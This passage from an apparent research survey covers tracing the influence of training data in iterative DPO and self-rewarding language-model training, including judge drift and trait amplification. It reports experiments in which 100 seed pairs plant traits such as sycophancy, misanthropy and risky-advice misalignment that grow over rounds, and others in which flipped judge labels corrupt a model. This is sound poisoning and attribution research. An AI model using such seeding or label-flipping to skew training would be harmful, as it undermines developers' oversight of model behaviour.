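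FrozenLake is the exception in the table. Including the sampling term raised the correlation from 0.461 to 0.687, and without it RL-IF did no better than TracIn. The two lower figures have wide error bars, about 0.16 each. Liu and colleagues point to the learning rate, which was 50 times higher than on the robots, and the much lower curvature of the loss. They combine these with a measure of how strongly action probabilities respond to the weights, and the resulting ratio is about 18,000 times higher for FrozenLake than for Ant. The ratio is only a rough diagnostic, because it divides by the curvature, whereas in their theoretical bound a higher curvature allows a larger sampling effect. FrozenLake also used plain gradient descent, as the derivation assumes, and had no penalty for drifting from the round's starting policy, while Ant used Adam and had the strongest penalty of any task.

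The theoretical argument for a small sampling effect rests on a shrinking learning rate. Let $\rho_t$ be an upper limit on the sampling effect in round $t$ relative to the largest possible optimization effect. Over all later rounds, Liu and colleagues bound the relative gap between the full estimate and the one without sampling by

$$\prod_{t}(1+\rho_t)-1$$

They then assume that the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/h$ in the $h$-th round after the removed example. This makes $\rho_t$ at most $\alpha/h$ for some constant $\alpha$, and the bound grows roughly as $\alpha(1+\log n)$ over $n$ rounds, provided that this quantity stays small. With a constant learning rate, the same product is $(1+\rho)^n-1$, which grows exponentially. The difference is large when both constants are 0.1:

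| Later rounds | Bound with a shrinking learning rate | Bound with a constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 39% | 159% |
| 30 | 55% | 1,645% |

The same formula gives either logarithmic growth or the exponential growth that Hu and colleagues feared, depending on the schedule. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each of their tasks. Both growth rates are upper bounds, so the real gap could be far smaller, but the theory gives no general reason to ignore the sampling effect. Liu and colleagues say that this effect need not always be small and that predicting when it dominates is an open question.

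Nobody has measured the sampling term in continual iterative DPO. Some features of DPO should make it larger than in the robot experiments, especially the selection of rare responses from many samples. In the last section's toy model of effusive answers, the sampling term was 58% as large as the optimization term in the first round. Small learning rates should make it smaller. Until someone measures it on preference data, dropping it is a choice made for convenience.

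### What is gained by looking further ahead

The case for following influence over several rounds doesn't depend on this dispute. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed individual records and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some records that steadied the lander looked harmful at first but proved useful later. Measuring over only one round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. Similarly, a preference pair in DPO could make responses slightly worse at first but more varied, which would give the judge better candidates in the next round.

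When retraining uses recorded data, there is no sampling effect by construction. In this setting, RL-IF's scores stayed well correlated with the true effects measured by retraining over horizons of up to five rounds. TracIn was accurate over one round but failed over longer horizons.

Their filtering method, RINSE, uses this. It trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, scores every record in it with the optimization-only version of RL-IF, and discards some of the most harmful. It then returns to the start of the window and retrains on the remaining records. On six control and navigation tasks, RINSE needed on average 43% less collected data than standard PPO to reach the same performance. It also needed less data than the one-round filter of Hu and colleagues on all six tasks, and less running time on five. Looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no further benefit.

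RINSE also worked on a language model. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text, with 64 responses and 32 updates per round and windows of two rounds. RINSE reached the standard run's lowest toxicity more than three times as fast as that run did, and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter. At the same level of toxicity, its text was slightly more varied than the standard model's and no less fluent when scored by a separate language model. The comparison with the one-round filter may overstate RINSE's advantage, because both methods ran with a discard ratio of 10%, while Hu and colleagues had discarded about half of each round's records in their own version of this task.

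These results support using long-range scores to clean data. They provide little evidence about the sampling effect, because RINSE replays recorded data within each window, and a replay score is the right one for that purpose. The toxicity experiment, the only one with a language model, did not estimate the sampling term.

### When small steps make replay accurate

Rege approaches the gap between replay and recollection from the other side, by asking when it must be small. For the two-option bandit of the last section, with the probability $p$ always between $c$ and $1-c$ and sufficiently small learning rates, he proves that the influence of round $t$ under recollection differs from its expected influence under replay by at most

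$$\frac{K\,n}{16\,c^3}\;\eta_t\sum_{u>t}\eta_u$$

where $n$ is the number of later rounds and $K$ limits how fast the measured behaviour changes with $p$. Halving every learning rate divides this bound by four. The influence itself only halves, roughly, so replay becomes relatively more accurate as steps get smaller.

In the same proof, the replay influence is at most $K\eta/(4c)$. With three later rounds and a constant learning rate, the gap is guaranteed to stay below a tenth of that maximum if $\eta$ is below about $0.044\,c^2$. This means $\eta<0.00044$ for $c=0.1$, and $\eta<0.0000044$ for $c=0.01$, where the behaviour may be as rare as 1%. These are worst-case figures for a bandit, and DPO learning rates are on a different scale. The dependence on $c$ is still informative, because people often want to trace rare traits.

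The theorem also keeps the number of rounds fixed while the steps shrink, so in the limit the model hardly learns anything. The same guarantee therefore doesn't apply if a developer halves the learning rate and trains for twice as long. In the toy model, a small change to a trait when it was at 1% grew about 25-fold by the time the trait reached 50%, however small the steps. Replay stays accurate when the total change in behaviour over the rest of training is small, but iterative DPO is usually meant to produce a large change.

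### Letting the data respond for a few rounds

Rege defines a series of effects between replay and full recollection. The altered model generates the data for the next $L$ rounds. An unaltered copy, trained on the same new data with $z$ still in place, then generates the data for the remaining rounds, and the altered model continues to learn from it. $L=0$ gives the expected replay effect, and letting $L$ cover all later rounds gives full recollection.

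The approximation leaves out influence that stays in the weights for more than $L$ rounds before it first affects the generated data. Rege bounds the error by

$$a\sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T}q_s\,v_s\prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1}r_u$$

In this sum, $a$ bounds how far the example moves the weights directly, and $r_u$ bounds how much training on the same data in round $u$ can magnify a difference in weights. The factor $q_s$ bounds how strongly the data in round $s$ depend on the weights, and $v_s$ is the spread in expected final behaviour between the datasets that round could produce. A developer who could estimate these quantities would choose the smallest $L$ with an acceptable remainder.

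Suppose ten later rounds have the same $q$ and $v$. If each round halves a difference in the weights, the remainder at $L=3$ is about 12% of the bound at $L=0$. If differences persist undiminished, it is 70%. Resetting the reference model in every round tends to make differences persist, as the cancellation above showed, so short windows may be a poor choice for continual DPO. For restarted DPO, $L=1$ is exact, because restarting makes $r_u$ zero and the altered and unaltered models are the same after one round of new responses.

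The scheme saves less computation than it may appear to. Once the first new round differs from the recorded one, the old files for later rounds no longer follow from it, so the unaltered copy must generate new responses. Reusing the old files after $L$ rounds would take much less computation, but it would add an error that the bound does not cover.

Rege also gives a formula that needs no new responses at all. If the model affects later data only through its response probabilities, as it does with fixed prompts and a fixed judge, one can replay the recorded data and weight each recorded future by

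$$\prod_i\frac{\pi_{\text{altered}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where the product covers every later response. The formula is exact on average provided that the original model could have produced everything the altered one could. Its weakness is noise. With 10,000 later responses and a typical difference of 0.05 in each log ratio, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of about 5 if the differences are independent. It would then take around $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, recorded runs to provide as much information as one new run. With differences of 0.01, about three would do. So reweighting is realistic only for examples whose removal barely changes the model.

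### Other estimators answer different questions

Several other methods also reach beyond a single round or stage, and it is easy to mistake them for estimates of the recollection effect.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE for models that haven't converged and for training in several stages. Unrolling follows an example's effect through every later update, as the product of $A$ matrices does. SOURCE avoids most of this computation by dividing the run into segments and treating the curvature and gradients within each segment as stationary and independent (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). If the average curvature over $q$ steps is $\bar H$, the product of $q$ matrices is approximately $e^{-\eta q\bar H}$, so one curvature estimate per segment can replace one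 per step.

Each round of iterative DPO would be a natural segment for SOURCE. SOURCE could then estimate how a fine-tuning example or an early preference pair affects the final model through the weights, assuming that all later datasets stay as recorded. This replay effect would again be zero for every first-round occurrence in restarted training. SOURCE would also need the $R$ term for DPO with a moving reference.

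As Rege describes it, RFT-Inf (Tan et al., 2025) retraces the path of optimization to estimate how removing a sample from the dataset would change the final reward in reinforcement fine-tuning. This is closer to what a developer might ask about a prompt file. The model may have seen the sample many times, so the score covers all its occurrences together. In iterative DPO, the corresponding unit would be a prompt or human-labelled pair that several rounds reuse. Adding up single-occurrence scores from RL-IF gives the same quantity only to first order.

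Off-policy influence estimates which prompts would be most useful to the current model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Generating responses is the slowest part of such training. In their setup, generating one batch took 320 seconds, while a gradient step took 36. They therefore sample several responses to each prompt only once, from the starting model, and reuse them throughout training.

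At each selection stage, the method calculates the current model's gradient on each prompt's stored responses, weighting each token by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it. It ranks prompts by how similar this gradient is to the gradient on a validation set, then trains on the top 10% until the next stage. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.66 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy as with all the data, and was about 2.2 times faster including selection time.

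The stored responses are an imperfect substitute for fresh ones. After 200 steps, the estimated and true gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.6 for 40 of 50 prompts. Zhu and colleagues do not analyze the error and rely on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the starting model always or never solved a prompt, the estimated gradient for that prompt is zero, even if the current model solves it half the time. In iterative DPO, using stored responses could reduce the computation needed to choose prompts for the next round, but it would not show how the final model would differ if an earlier preference pair had been left out.

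### What the estimates cost

| Method | What it estimates | New responses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | replay effect across stages | none | curvature and gradients for each segment |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | replay effect of one occurrence | none | a backward pass through every stored step |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | recollection effect, to first order | none | the same, plus gradients for all generated responses |
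| Letting data respond for $L$ rounds | a point between replay and recollection | all later rounds in general | repeated training for each removed example |
| Off-policy influence | a prompt's usefulness to the current model | one initial set | a gradient for each prompt at each stage |

RL-IF takes less compute than retraining, but it needs a Hessian-vector product at every step, which can be computed without building the Hessian. In the control tasks, scoring and retraining on the filtered data added 62% to 128% to the time per round. For the language model, Liu and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the simpler Gauss-Newton matrix and trained small adapters instead of all the weights. Each step then took about 1.5 times as long as in standard training.

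Storage could be the larger obstacle with full-weight training. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. One round of 20,000 pairs in batches of 64 has 313 steps, so keeping the weights from every step would take about 4.4 terabytes per round, not counting AdamW's running averages. Saving fewer checkpoints and recomputing the steps between them reduces storage but requires more computation.

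The sampling term adds little computation. The backward pass already produces a score for every later pair, and computing $B$ requires only the gradient of the log-probabilities of that round's responses, weighted by those scores. For a round of 20,000 prompts with four responses each, this means one extra gradient calculation over 80,000 responses and no new text generation. A developer could therefore compute the scores with and without the term and see whether the ranking of early pairs changes.

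Checking the scores takes much more computation than producing them. With three random seeds, the test on each robot took 9,600 retraining runs but covered only two rounds and large groups of records. Liu and colleagues removed groups because the effect of a single record on these tasks was too small to measure reliably.

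## What changes when the model labels its own data?

The estimators in the last section assume a fixed judge, so they account for an early example's effect on later data only through the responses the model writes. In self-rewarding training, the model also scores its own responses, so an early example changes the judge as well. It can reverse the label on a later pair even if both responses stay the same.

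### What a changing judge adds

The toy model of effusive and plain answers needs one more term to cover this. Its judge preferred the effusive answer in 80% of mixed pairs, whatever the model was like. Suppose instead that this probability is $q(t)$, where $t$ is still the model's log odds of answering effusively. The expected rise in $t$ over a round is then $10(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$, and a round multiplies a small difference in $t$ by

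$$1+10(2q-1)\,p(1-p)(1-2p)+20\,q'(t)\,p(1-p)$$

The last term is new. If $q$ rises by 0.05 per unit of $t$, it adds $20\times0.05\times0.16=0.16$ at $p=0.2$ and raises the first-round factor from about 1.58 to 1.74.

This takes very few changed labels. A human-labelled pair that raises $t$ by 0.05 raises $q$ by only a quarter of a percentage point. With the same random draws, that changes the winner in an average of 0.08 of the first round's 32 mixed pairs, or about one label every twelve runs. But each changed label moves $t$ by 0.1, because it replaces a push of 0.05 towards plain answers with a push of 0.05 towards effusive ones. The average extra movement is therefore 0.008, which is 16% of the original 0.05 increase.

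The part of the factor that comes from responses changes sign at $p=0.5$. The judge's part stays positive while $q$ rises with $t$, so it can keep an effect growing after the responses have stopped contributing. Using expected values from the same starting point, the running product after two rounds is 2.76, compared with 2.05 for the fixed judge. After three rounds the two are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.93, because the trait is closer to saturation. These numbers are invented, and a real judge could instead become stricter about effusive answers as the model becomes more effusive, which would make $q'$ negative and damp the effect.

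RL-IF could in principle include this route, because in the pipeline of Yuan and colleagues the judgments are also text that the model samples. The probability $P_t$ of generating a round's data then covers both kinds of text:

$$\log P_t=\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)+\sum_{i,k}\log\pi_\theta(j_{ik}\mid x,y_i)$$

for each prompt $x$, where $j_{ik}$ is the $k$-th judgment of response $y_i$. With four responses and three judgments of each, a prompt has sixteen log-probabilities instead of four, and the developer has to store all twelve judgments. This extension is an inference from the RL-IF formula, and nobody has tested it.

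### What happens if the judge stays frozen

The clearest measurement of the judge's part comes from Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (a different group from the one that developed off-policy influence). They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's scores and those of a trusted evaluator, measured on answers that the model currently writes. If $o$ is the evaluator's score and $r_\theta$ the model's, both between 0 and 1, then

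$$\text{SRF}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\big]$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of answers on which the two agree. It can fall even if the model judges any given answer as well as before, because the model may start writing answers that are harder to judge.

In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered safety questions and judged each answer safe or unsafe, with GPT-5 as the trusted evaluator. Initially, GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the answers good, and fidelity was 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues then flipped a chosen fraction of the correct labels in the first round only. Flipping 15% of them, for example, lowers that round's fidelity to 72.1%.

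Two branches started from each corrupted dataset. Both had the same first update, with identical prompts, responses, labels and settings. After that, one branch used the current model as its judge, and the other used a copy of the initial model. Both generated new responses in every round. The table shows the change in answer quality, in percentage points, from the end of the first round to the end of the third.

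| Fidelity of first-round labels | Change with the model's current judgment | Change with the frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

A check after the first round could easily have missed the problem. At 76.3% fidelity, the model with the changing judge finished 6.1 points below where it started and 7.2 points below where it stood after the first update. The first update must therefore have raised answer quality by about one point, even though a tenth of the correct labels had been flipped.

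The published figures also give a rough estimate of the flipped labels' total effect. Without flips, the model reached 92.2% with its own changing judgment and 91.5% with a frozen judge. With 15% of the correct labels flipped, the final figures work out to 76.6% and 89.3%. The same bad labels, present for one round, therefore lowered the final figure by about 15.6 points with the changing judge and 2.2 with the frozen one. This is close to a recollection effect for a whole group of labels, except that the comparison corrects the labels instead of removing the pairs.

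Since the two branches differ only in the judge, the gap between them shows how much the changing judge amplified the initial damage. The frozen-judge branch still includes effects that pass through the weights and through new responses, and separating them would require a third branch that replays recorded data. The experiment also doesn't measure the influence of any single pair, because flipping 15% of the correct labels is a large disturbance and one pair's share of the damage needn't be proportional.

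The fidelity at which training starts to go wrong also depends on the model. With no flipped labels, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds of self-rewarding training.

Training on answers can damage the judge because the two share weights. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the answer loss, whose gradient is $g$, changes the judge's loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{judge}}\cdot g$, where $g_{\text{judge}}$ is the gradient of the judge's loss. Zhu and colleagues found that the two gradients generally point the same way when the labels come from the trusted evaluator, so a step that improves the answers generally improves the judgments too. Wrong labels can turn $g$ far enough to make the product negative, in which case the step makes the judge worse.

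This product is a TracIn score in which the behaviour $f$ is the judge's loss. A developer could therefore use a within-round method to list the pairs that changed the judge most, before the new judge labels any data. That would locate the start of the second route, but it wouldn't predict how far the effect goes.

### When is the record of the run enough?

The reweighting from the last section recovers a recollection effect from recorded runs, and Rege proves when logged data are sufficient for this. In his setting, each later interaction has a context, an action and a reward. For DPO, we can read these as the prompt, the responses and the label. Rege does not treat DPO, so the application below is an inference.

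The main condition is that the model's weights affect future data only through the probabilities of its own actions. Those probabilities and the training rule must be known, and the distribution of the logged data must determine the behaviour of interest. The original model must also have had some chance of producing any future that the altered model could produce, a condition called overlap. Prompts and labels may follow unknown rules, because their probabilities given the same history are the same for both models and so cancel in the reweighting ratio.

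A fixed judge meets the main condition. A judge that changes can also meet it, because the rules for prompts and labels may depend on anything in the log. For example, annotators may grow tired of flattery after reading hundreds of logged responses, as long as they would have reacted the same way had another model written them. A reward model retrained on the logged comparisons also meets the condition. But if removing a pair should also remove it from the reward model's training data, the reward model must be treated as part of the learner.

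A self-judge violates the condition as written, because its labels depend directly on the weights. The developer can still determine this dependence, since they have the model and can run it. They can treat sampled judgments as further actions and include their probabilities in the ratio, but this adds noise. With three judgments per response, the product has four times as many factors, which doubles the standard deviation of its logarithm if the factors vary independently and by similar amounts. In the earlier example with differences of 0.01 per response, matching the information from one new run would take about 55 recorded runs instead of three.

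Some pipelines calculate the label from the model's log-probabilities instead of sampling a judgment. Overlap then fails whenever the altered model would reverse a label, because the original model had zero probability of producing the reversed label. The solution is to treat labelling as part of the training rule. This means keeping the recorded responses, relabelling them with the altered model, and reweighting only for the change in the responses' probabilities.

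When the model labels its own data, "replay" could mean reusing the recorded responses with their labels, or reusing only the responses and labelling them again. Comparing the two would measure the influence that training data has through the judge's labels on those responses, without generating new ones. I know of no simpler test of whether that influence matters in a given pipeline.

Rege also derives an exact calculation for cases where the dependence on the weights is known and smooth. It works backwards from the last round and sums over every possible outcome of each round. These sums are feasible for a bandit but not for free text, where sampling would have to replace them.

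People can be harder to account for than a self-judge, because unrecorded conversations with the model may change what users of a chat product ask or which answers they expect. Their prompts and labels then depend on the weights in a way that the log doesn't show. Rege proves that logged data cannot determine the recollection effect in such cases. The proof reuses the earlier example with the unknown property $\gamma$, except that the last digit is now a verdict. Even unlimited recorded runs would reveal nothing about $\gamma$, and learning it requires showing people a different model and observing how they respond.

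### Remedies that act on the judge

Freezing the judge closes the second route completely, but it can limit what the model learns. In the runs without flipped labels, freezing lowered Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality by only 0.7 points, though the frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8% while the changing judge's rose to 91.1%. Other work found larger losses. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that kept improving through ten rounds and attributes this to a judge that trains alongside the model. In *RecurSE* (2026), which trains language models as judges, a frozen checker levelled off early, at 62.7% on a hard test.

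As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues choose 16 fixed question-answer pairs and calculate, at the start of each round, which directions in weight space would change the model's verdicts on them. Training then removes half of every update's movement along those directions, which to first order halves the update's effect on the 16 verdicts. Without flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.9%, 0.3 points below unrestricted training, and Llama-3.2-3B finished at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. An attribution method would have to apply the same projection to each training pair's gradient before scoring it.

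#### Training the model to judge its judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) deliberately trains the model to judge its own responses. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every response eleven times. For each prompt, the method picks the response whose scores vary most, and the model compares pairs of judgments of that response. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses.

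After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding training with the same length control. The evidence that the model became a better judge is mixed. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for self-rewarding training. When each model chose its own best and worst responses, both agreed with GPT-4 about 64.5% of the time. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain didn't last.

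The model also developed a bias toward higher scores when comparing judgments, preferring the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. Judge training stopped after those two rounds.

The advantage for attribution is that part of the judge's training becomes visible. A pair of judgments is an ordinary DPO example, so a within-round method can score the pair's effect on later verdicts. But the model now has a third role that depends on its weights, and this role enlarges the record, since one round produces about 385,000 judgments and up to 550,000 comparisons between them.

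#### Checking the judge against its earlier self

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) treats disagreement between successive models as a sign that the labels may be unreliable. The current model and the previous round's model each rank five responses by how much more likely they are to write each one than the initial model was. The agreement between the two rankings, averaged over all prompts, is a number $C$ between 0 and 1. Training uses the earlier soft-label loss, with $C$ as the probability for every pair. At a zero margin, $C=0.73$ gives a pair 46% of its usual push, and a value below one half would reverse the push.

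With the consistency weight, Llama 3 averaged 83.4% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 80.7% for self-rewarding training. Llama 2 averaged 50.5% and 40.1% respectively, so the main benefit there was preventing a collapse. A constant weight chosen by hand did nearly as well on Llama 2, at 50.0%, but reached only 81.3% on Llama 3. The consistency weight also raised agreement between the last two Llama 3 models from 0.46 to 0.92, but the models still ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly.

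The labelling rule makes CREAM easier to trace than a judge that writes explanations, because a developer can recompute any label from stored responses and model weights. However, the weight $C$ makes tracing harder because it depends on two versions of the model and on every response in the round. An early example that alters one ranking therefore slightly changes the weight of every pair. The constant weight would avoid this dependence but reduce performance somewhat.

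#### Making two internal judges agree

A model trained with DPO can label preference pairs using either the verdict it gives when prompted or the reward implied by its log-probabilities. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that these two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about the rate expected by chance.

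Their method gets a prediction from both judges for each pair at every training step. An additional loss reduces the difference between the two predictions, and the DPO loss applies only when both predict the same winner. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while standard self-rewarding training ended at 10.7%, roughly where it began. In the last round, leaving out either the additional loss or the step-by-step selection lowered the win rate by a little over two points.

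This remedy harms traceability the most because a round no longer has a fixed labelled dataset. The weights at each step determine whether a pair enters the DPO loss and with which label. An example can therefore change the labels of other pairs later in the same round, so the frozen-dataset assumption fails even between consecutive checkpoints. Logging every label and skipped pair would record what the model trained on, but wouldn't show how that data would have differed without a given example.

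#### Replacing the judge at fixed points

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system for improving AI agents in which the evaluators can also change. Evaluators stay fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a challenger can replace the current evaluator only after the two are compared on a fixed set of objective or human labels. Every score record lists the evaluators that affected it. When an evaluator is replaced, the system erases the records that depended on it and can then score the stored outputs again with the new evaluator.

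Iterative DPO could adopt most of this by using the same copy of the model as judge for several rounds and recording the judge's version with each label. An early example could then change the judge only when the judge is replaced. Erasing would be harder to adopt, because deleting an old label doesn't undo the training that used it.

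## Do small effects grow, persist or fade over the rounds?

The most direct evidence comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, mentioned earlier for traits that reached extreme levels. Researchers at the University of Chicago used a small seed dataset to give a model a trait, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further, which describes their supervised fine-tuning results fairly well but not their continual DPO results.

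### A trait planted with 100 pairs

The study covers seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), luckiness (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and misalignment, which in the seed data meant risky financial advice. The supervised experiments used several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The DPO experiments used only Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four of the traits (luckiness, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy). They went as follows:

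1. In the seed cycle, train on 100 pairs. The chosen responses come from the seed dataset and the rejected ones from the initial model.
2. In each later cycle, take 40 to 160 prompts, mostly requests for everyday advice. The latest model writes the chosen response and the initial model writes the rejected one.
3. Train for one pass with DPO, using the latest model as both the starting point and the reference.

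No judge compares the responses. The newer model's answer wins by rule, which stands in for users who always prefer the latest version.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 100, with separate scores for the trait and for coherence. A run counted as amplification if the trait score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

Luckiness grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Coherence mostly stayed high but dropped sharply in three of the luckiness runs, all with large datasets and a small $\beta$. In one representative run, sentences also became very short by the fourth cycle, a less obvious form of damage. Growth was sensitive to the learning rate but occurred across a range of batch sizes.

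In the early rounds, the models scored very close to the initial model. A developer who checked for the trait after the first round would have found little sign of it, even though the seed pairs had already set the direction of the later rounds.

Without the seed cycle, the initial model would have written both responses in each of the next cycle's pairs, so those pairs would have had no systematic direction. Nearly all of the growth in the planted trait should therefore be a recollection effect of the 100 seed pairs as a group. Their replay effect could be much smaller, because the model would still learn the trait from the recorded later pairs. An unseeded run might still change, however, because training noise would create some small difference between the latest model and the initial one, and later cycles would magnify that difference instead of the planted trait.

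### Why restarting stops the growth

When each cycle started again from the initial model, the luckiness and misanthropy scores mostly stayed flat. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, where the score rose but stopped rising after the second cycle. Because the seed cycle had barely changed the scores, we can't tell from flat scores whether a trait persisted or faded.

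Luckiness also grew reliably in a third variant, which kept the weights but took the rejected responses from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model.

A simple linear model, which is not in the paper, fits all three results. At the start of a cycle every margin is zero, so the average update depends on the difference between the average gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. As noted earlier, the average gradient is zero for responses that the model itself wrote. In continual training this removes the chosen half, leaving only a push away from the older model's responses. For small changes, that push is proportional to the gap between the two models that wrote the pair. Let $d_j$ be the distance from the initial model in the trait's direction after $j$ cycles, with $d_0=1$ for the seed model, and let one cycle of training add $a$ times the gap. Then

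$$\begin{aligned}\text{continual, initial model rejected:}\quad & d_j=(1+a)\,d_{j-1}\\ \text{continual, older model rejected:}\quad & d_j=d_{j-1}+a\,(d_{j-1}-d_{j-2})\\ \text{restarted:}\quad & d_j=a\,d_{j-1}\end{aligned}$$

Four cycles after the seed, the distances are:

| Variant | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Continual, initial model rejected | 5.1 | 16 |
| Continual, older model rejected | 1.9 | 5 |
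| Restarted | 0.06 | 1 |

When $a$ is near one, the effect grows in both continual variants and stays level in the restarted one, as in the experiments. More training per cycle raises $a$, which may be why the effect grew in the restarted runs only under the most aggressive settings. The linear model leaves out saturation, so it can't explain why that growth stopped.

These results come from one small model, small datasets and a rule that always favours the newer response. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the DPO experiments. In an ordinary pipeline, the current model writes both responses and a judge chooses between them, so the judge's choices determine the direction of training instead of the gap between models.

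### Supervised fine-tuning mostly copies

In the supervised experiments, each cycle normally restarted from the initial model and trained it to imitate the previous model's answers. Small effects rarely grew. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated ones per cycle, luckiness rose, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets kept bliss roughly constant, in some runs for at least 20 cycles. Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers produced 12 cases of growth in 270 runs.

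The researchers then repeated some of the supervised runs that had shown growth, using new random seeds. When they reused the seed model, growth recurred in 0 of 10 runs for luckiness and 5 of 10 for sycophancy. When they also retrained the seed model, growth did not recur for either trait. Across all the supervised replications, including other traits and settings, growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs with the original seed model and 1 of 170 with a retrained one. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of the 43, and none of these counts includes DPO runs.

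Many of the retrained models never acquired the trait strongly. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seed model's score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, and two more examples raised it past 80%. Removing one or two examples near such a threshold could decide whether the seed model has any trait to pass on. But the difference between 24 and 26 examples in the luckiness runs is poor evidence that those two examples mattered, since changing only the random seed usually made the growth disappear.

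Keeping the weights between rounds was not enough to cause growth, as no trait grew noticeably in a version of the document experiment that never restarted. The linear model also explains this result. Training a model to imitate its own samples gives an average gradient of zero, so the weights don't move systematically in any direction. In DPO, the rejected response adds a systematic push.

### Older evidence from format and length

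Earlier experiments with ordinary judges also found growth. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first examined how little data it takes to bias a judge. They removed every example containing a list from a reward model's training data, then added back a few pairs in which the response with a list won. Before any pairs were added back, the reward model preferred the list 51% of the time when two responses were otherwise identical. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 of them, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

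They then used a reward model biased towards both lists and bold text as a fixed judge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One run used all 60,000 prompts at once, with responses from the starting model. Another split them into three rounds of 20,000, with new responses and a new reference model each time. After the first round, the iterative model was already about as biased as the one trained on all 60,000 prompts, and its bias kept rising in later rounds.

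Once the model had learned from 20,000 pairs, three times as much data from the same starting model added little bias, while newer responses added more. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new responses from that of the new reference model, which allows further drift even without new responses.

Response length grew in the same way. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers were initially about a third shorter than GPT-4's. After three iterations with a fixed reward model, its answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's. The model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after a correction for length. Training for more epochs on the first dataset brought no significant gains.

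Their remedy adds $\alpha$ times the difference in length, chosen minus rejected, to the DPO margin. They set $\alpha=0.02$ from the second iteration on. At the start of a round, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer has a margin of 2 instead of 0, so its weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. With this change, the average response length stayed close to GPT-4's through all three iterations, and the length-corrected win rate reached 50.5%.

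#### When the last round supplies the labels

A model trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio between the model's probability for a response and its reference's. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this reward to label new pairs in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO on preference data labelled by GPT-4. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit reward form the next pair.

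This reward favours whatever the previous round made more likely. If the next round reached the exact DPO solution for it, with the same $\beta$, then

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)+C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Each round would repeat the previous round's change in full. A bias that the original labels introduced would therefore keep growing at a steady rate, as in the middle row of the table above with $a=1$.

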